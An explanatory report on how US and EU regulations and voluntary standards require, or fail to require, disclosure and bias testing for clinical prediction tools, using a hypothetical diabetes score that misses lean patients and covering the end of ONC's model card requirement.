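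The developer must disclose whether the tool uses any of nine kinds of information: race, ethnicity, language, sexual orientation, gender identity, sex, date of birth, social circumstances, and assessments of health status. BMI is not among them because the federal data standard classifies height and weight as vital signs, so the card for the hospital's score would have to mention age but could omit BMI.

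The developer must also report how valid and fair the tool is, but the regulation does not specify which groups a fairness test should compare. The developer may state that no information is available for 11 of the 31 items, including fairness in data from another source and in the hospital's own data.

Under a separate requirement, the developer must analyse the tool's risks under eight headings, including validity, fairness and safety, and take steps to reduce them. This comes closer to protecting lean patients, because a score that misses 80% of lean people with diabetes has a problem with validity and safety whether or not it breaks civil-rights law. But a developer could complete the analysis without comparing BMI groups.

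If the hospital had built the score itself, the software would only have to let staff record the same 31 items. The software company is not responsible for what staff enter (ONC, 2024). Staff can also add their own items, such as the score's sensitivity in people with a BMI below 25.

### The end of the model card

These disclosure and risk-management requirements end on 28 December 2026. In December 2025, ONC proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and abolishing the model card, according to its page on the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final rule, HTI-5, removes only 14 criteria (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), but it still abolishes the model card. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* confirms that most of the rule takes effect on 28 December.

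ONC's reasons, as summarised in Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC adds that lower barriers will bring in more competitors and give hospitals more choice. HHS expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion (Pennic, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026), but that figure does not show what the model cards cost.

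California's attorney general had opposed the change in a letter of February 2026. ONC had argued that no public evidence showed a single doctor, nurse or administrator using a model card. The attorney general replied that the state's own inquiry, which began in 2022, had found a need for such information, because many hospitals relied on a vendor's assurance that its tools were unbiased and generally could not see how the vendor had built them. The attorney general also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The respondents were members of a group that promotes model cards, so they probably valued transparency more than most, and their ratings do not show that they used the cards.

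In response to ONC's proposal, some public commenters pointed out that the main readers of a model card are the hospital committees that buy and oversee software, not clinicians at the bedside. This seems right for the invented hospital, where a committee has time to study training data but a doctor seeing patients doesn't.

The attorney general also argued that the change makes Section 1557 harder to comply with. The hospital must still try to find out whether its score uses age or race, but the certification rules will no longer require the developer to tell the hospital.

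### Medical-device law in the United States and Europe

The FDA can fill the gap only for tools it reviews. Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, software is not a medical device if it meets several conditions, including that it does not analyse medical images and that a doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendation. The chest X-ray network that Lagari and colleagues tested fails the first of these, but a score that displays its inputs and weights might meet all the conditions. Nonalgorithmic notes that many tools inside record software fall outside FDA review.

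For software that needs review, the FDA published draft guidance in January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It recommends that manufacturers report performance in relevant subgroups, such as those defined by sex, age and race. A manufacturer could add BMI groups, and an FDA reviewer could ask for them, but the guidance would not be binding even in final form.

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, diagnostic software that contains AI generally counts as high-risk if European device law requires an independent body to assess it. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to use data that sufficiently represent the intended patients, and to examine the data for biases likely to affect health and safety or lead to unlawful discrimination.

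The reference to health and safety is not limited to protected groups, so it can apply to lean patients. A developer whose training records included few lean people, or labelled many of them as healthy because nobody had tested them, would have to consider whether this endangered patients. Article 13 also requires the instructions for use to describe performance for specific groups of patients where appropriate.

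These duties do not yet apply to the developer of a diabetes score. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, they apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028.

### Voluntary standards

Researchers have written standards that go further than the law, but journals and hospitals decide whether to enforce them. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item checklist for papers that develop or test a clinical prediction model, whether it uses regression or machine learning. Under the checklist, authors should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and describe any steps they took to make the model fair.

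The checklist gives sociodemographic groups as its example of key subgroups, so authors have to recognize for themselves that BMI matters. They could also report an AUC for each BMI group, as Pall and colleagues did, but omit sensitivity, which would show what share of cases the model missed. TRIPOD+AI sets standards for reporting, so a paper can meet all of them and still describe a poor model.

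*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out the 29 STANDING Together recommendations for people who create or use health datasets. Creators should describe who is in the data, who is missing and how they assigned the labels. Users should identify in advance the groups at risk of harm in their application, and compare the model's performance across them. For a diabetes score, a careful user would include lean people among these groups, and could use a method such as G-AUDIT to check the data.

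An older framework, *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022), starts with possible failures instead of a list of groups. The hospital and the developer write down how the tool could go wrong and how serious each failure would be. They then search its errors for patterns, compare subgroups and test it with difficult or altered cases. This would probably expose the problem with the diabetes score if the hospital had blood results for people the score did not flag.

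The table applies each rule and standard to the hospital's score.

| | Status in December 2026 | Who should act | Must they look for missed lean patients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 | In force | Hospital | No, only for discrimination on the six listed grounds |
| ONC model card | Ends on 28 December | Software developer | No |
| ONC risk analysis | Ends on 28 December | Software developer | Not by name, but validity and safety could cover them |
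| FDA draft guidance | Not binding | Manufacturer, if the score is a device | No |
| EU AI Act | Not yet applicable to medical devices | Developer | Probably, if the bias could harm health |
| TRIPOD+AI | Voluntary | Authors of a paper | Only if they choose BMI as a key subgroup |
| STANDING Together | Voluntary | Creators and users of data | Only if they identify lean people as at risk |
| Medical algorithmic audit | Voluntary | Hospital and developer | Not by name, but a search of errors should find them |

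### Cost and the limits of protected groups

A hospital with a duty to check for lean patients whose diabetes the score misses would need to test about 1,000 lean patients to find 30 cases, if 3% of lean patients have undiagnosed diabetes. At the $100 per test that Coots and colleagues assumed, this would cost $100,000. Even then, 30 cases would give only a rough estimate of the score's sensitivity in lean people.

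That is a reason to place the duty on developers, since a company with a hundred hospital customers could run one large test and share the result. Hospitals would still need local checks, because models can behave differently in a new hospital, as Yang and colleagues found with X-rays. But those checks could be smaller if the hospital already had the developer's figures.

Limiting the legal duty to six characteristics can also be defended. Civil-rights law exists to prevent unequal treatment on particular grounds, and a duty to audit every possible group would never end. With enough combinations of age, sex, weight and illness, predictions will always be poor for some group by chance.

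A narrower rule could require developers to report sensitivity for people who have the disease but lack the model's dominant feature, which for this score means lean people with diabetes. This would avoid most of the difficulty because it adds only one group, chosen for a medical reason before anyone sees the results. None of the rules in the table requires such reporting.

For now, hospitals can write the 31 items into their purchase agreements, as Nonalgorithmic advises. It also advises them to record the alerts and outputs that staff override. Similar records revealed problems in WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, but the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them.

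A record of overridden alerts would not help the 68-year-old woman, because the score never flags her. To find patients like her, the hospital would have to require the developer to report the score's sensitivity for each BMI group, or test a sample of people the score did not flag.
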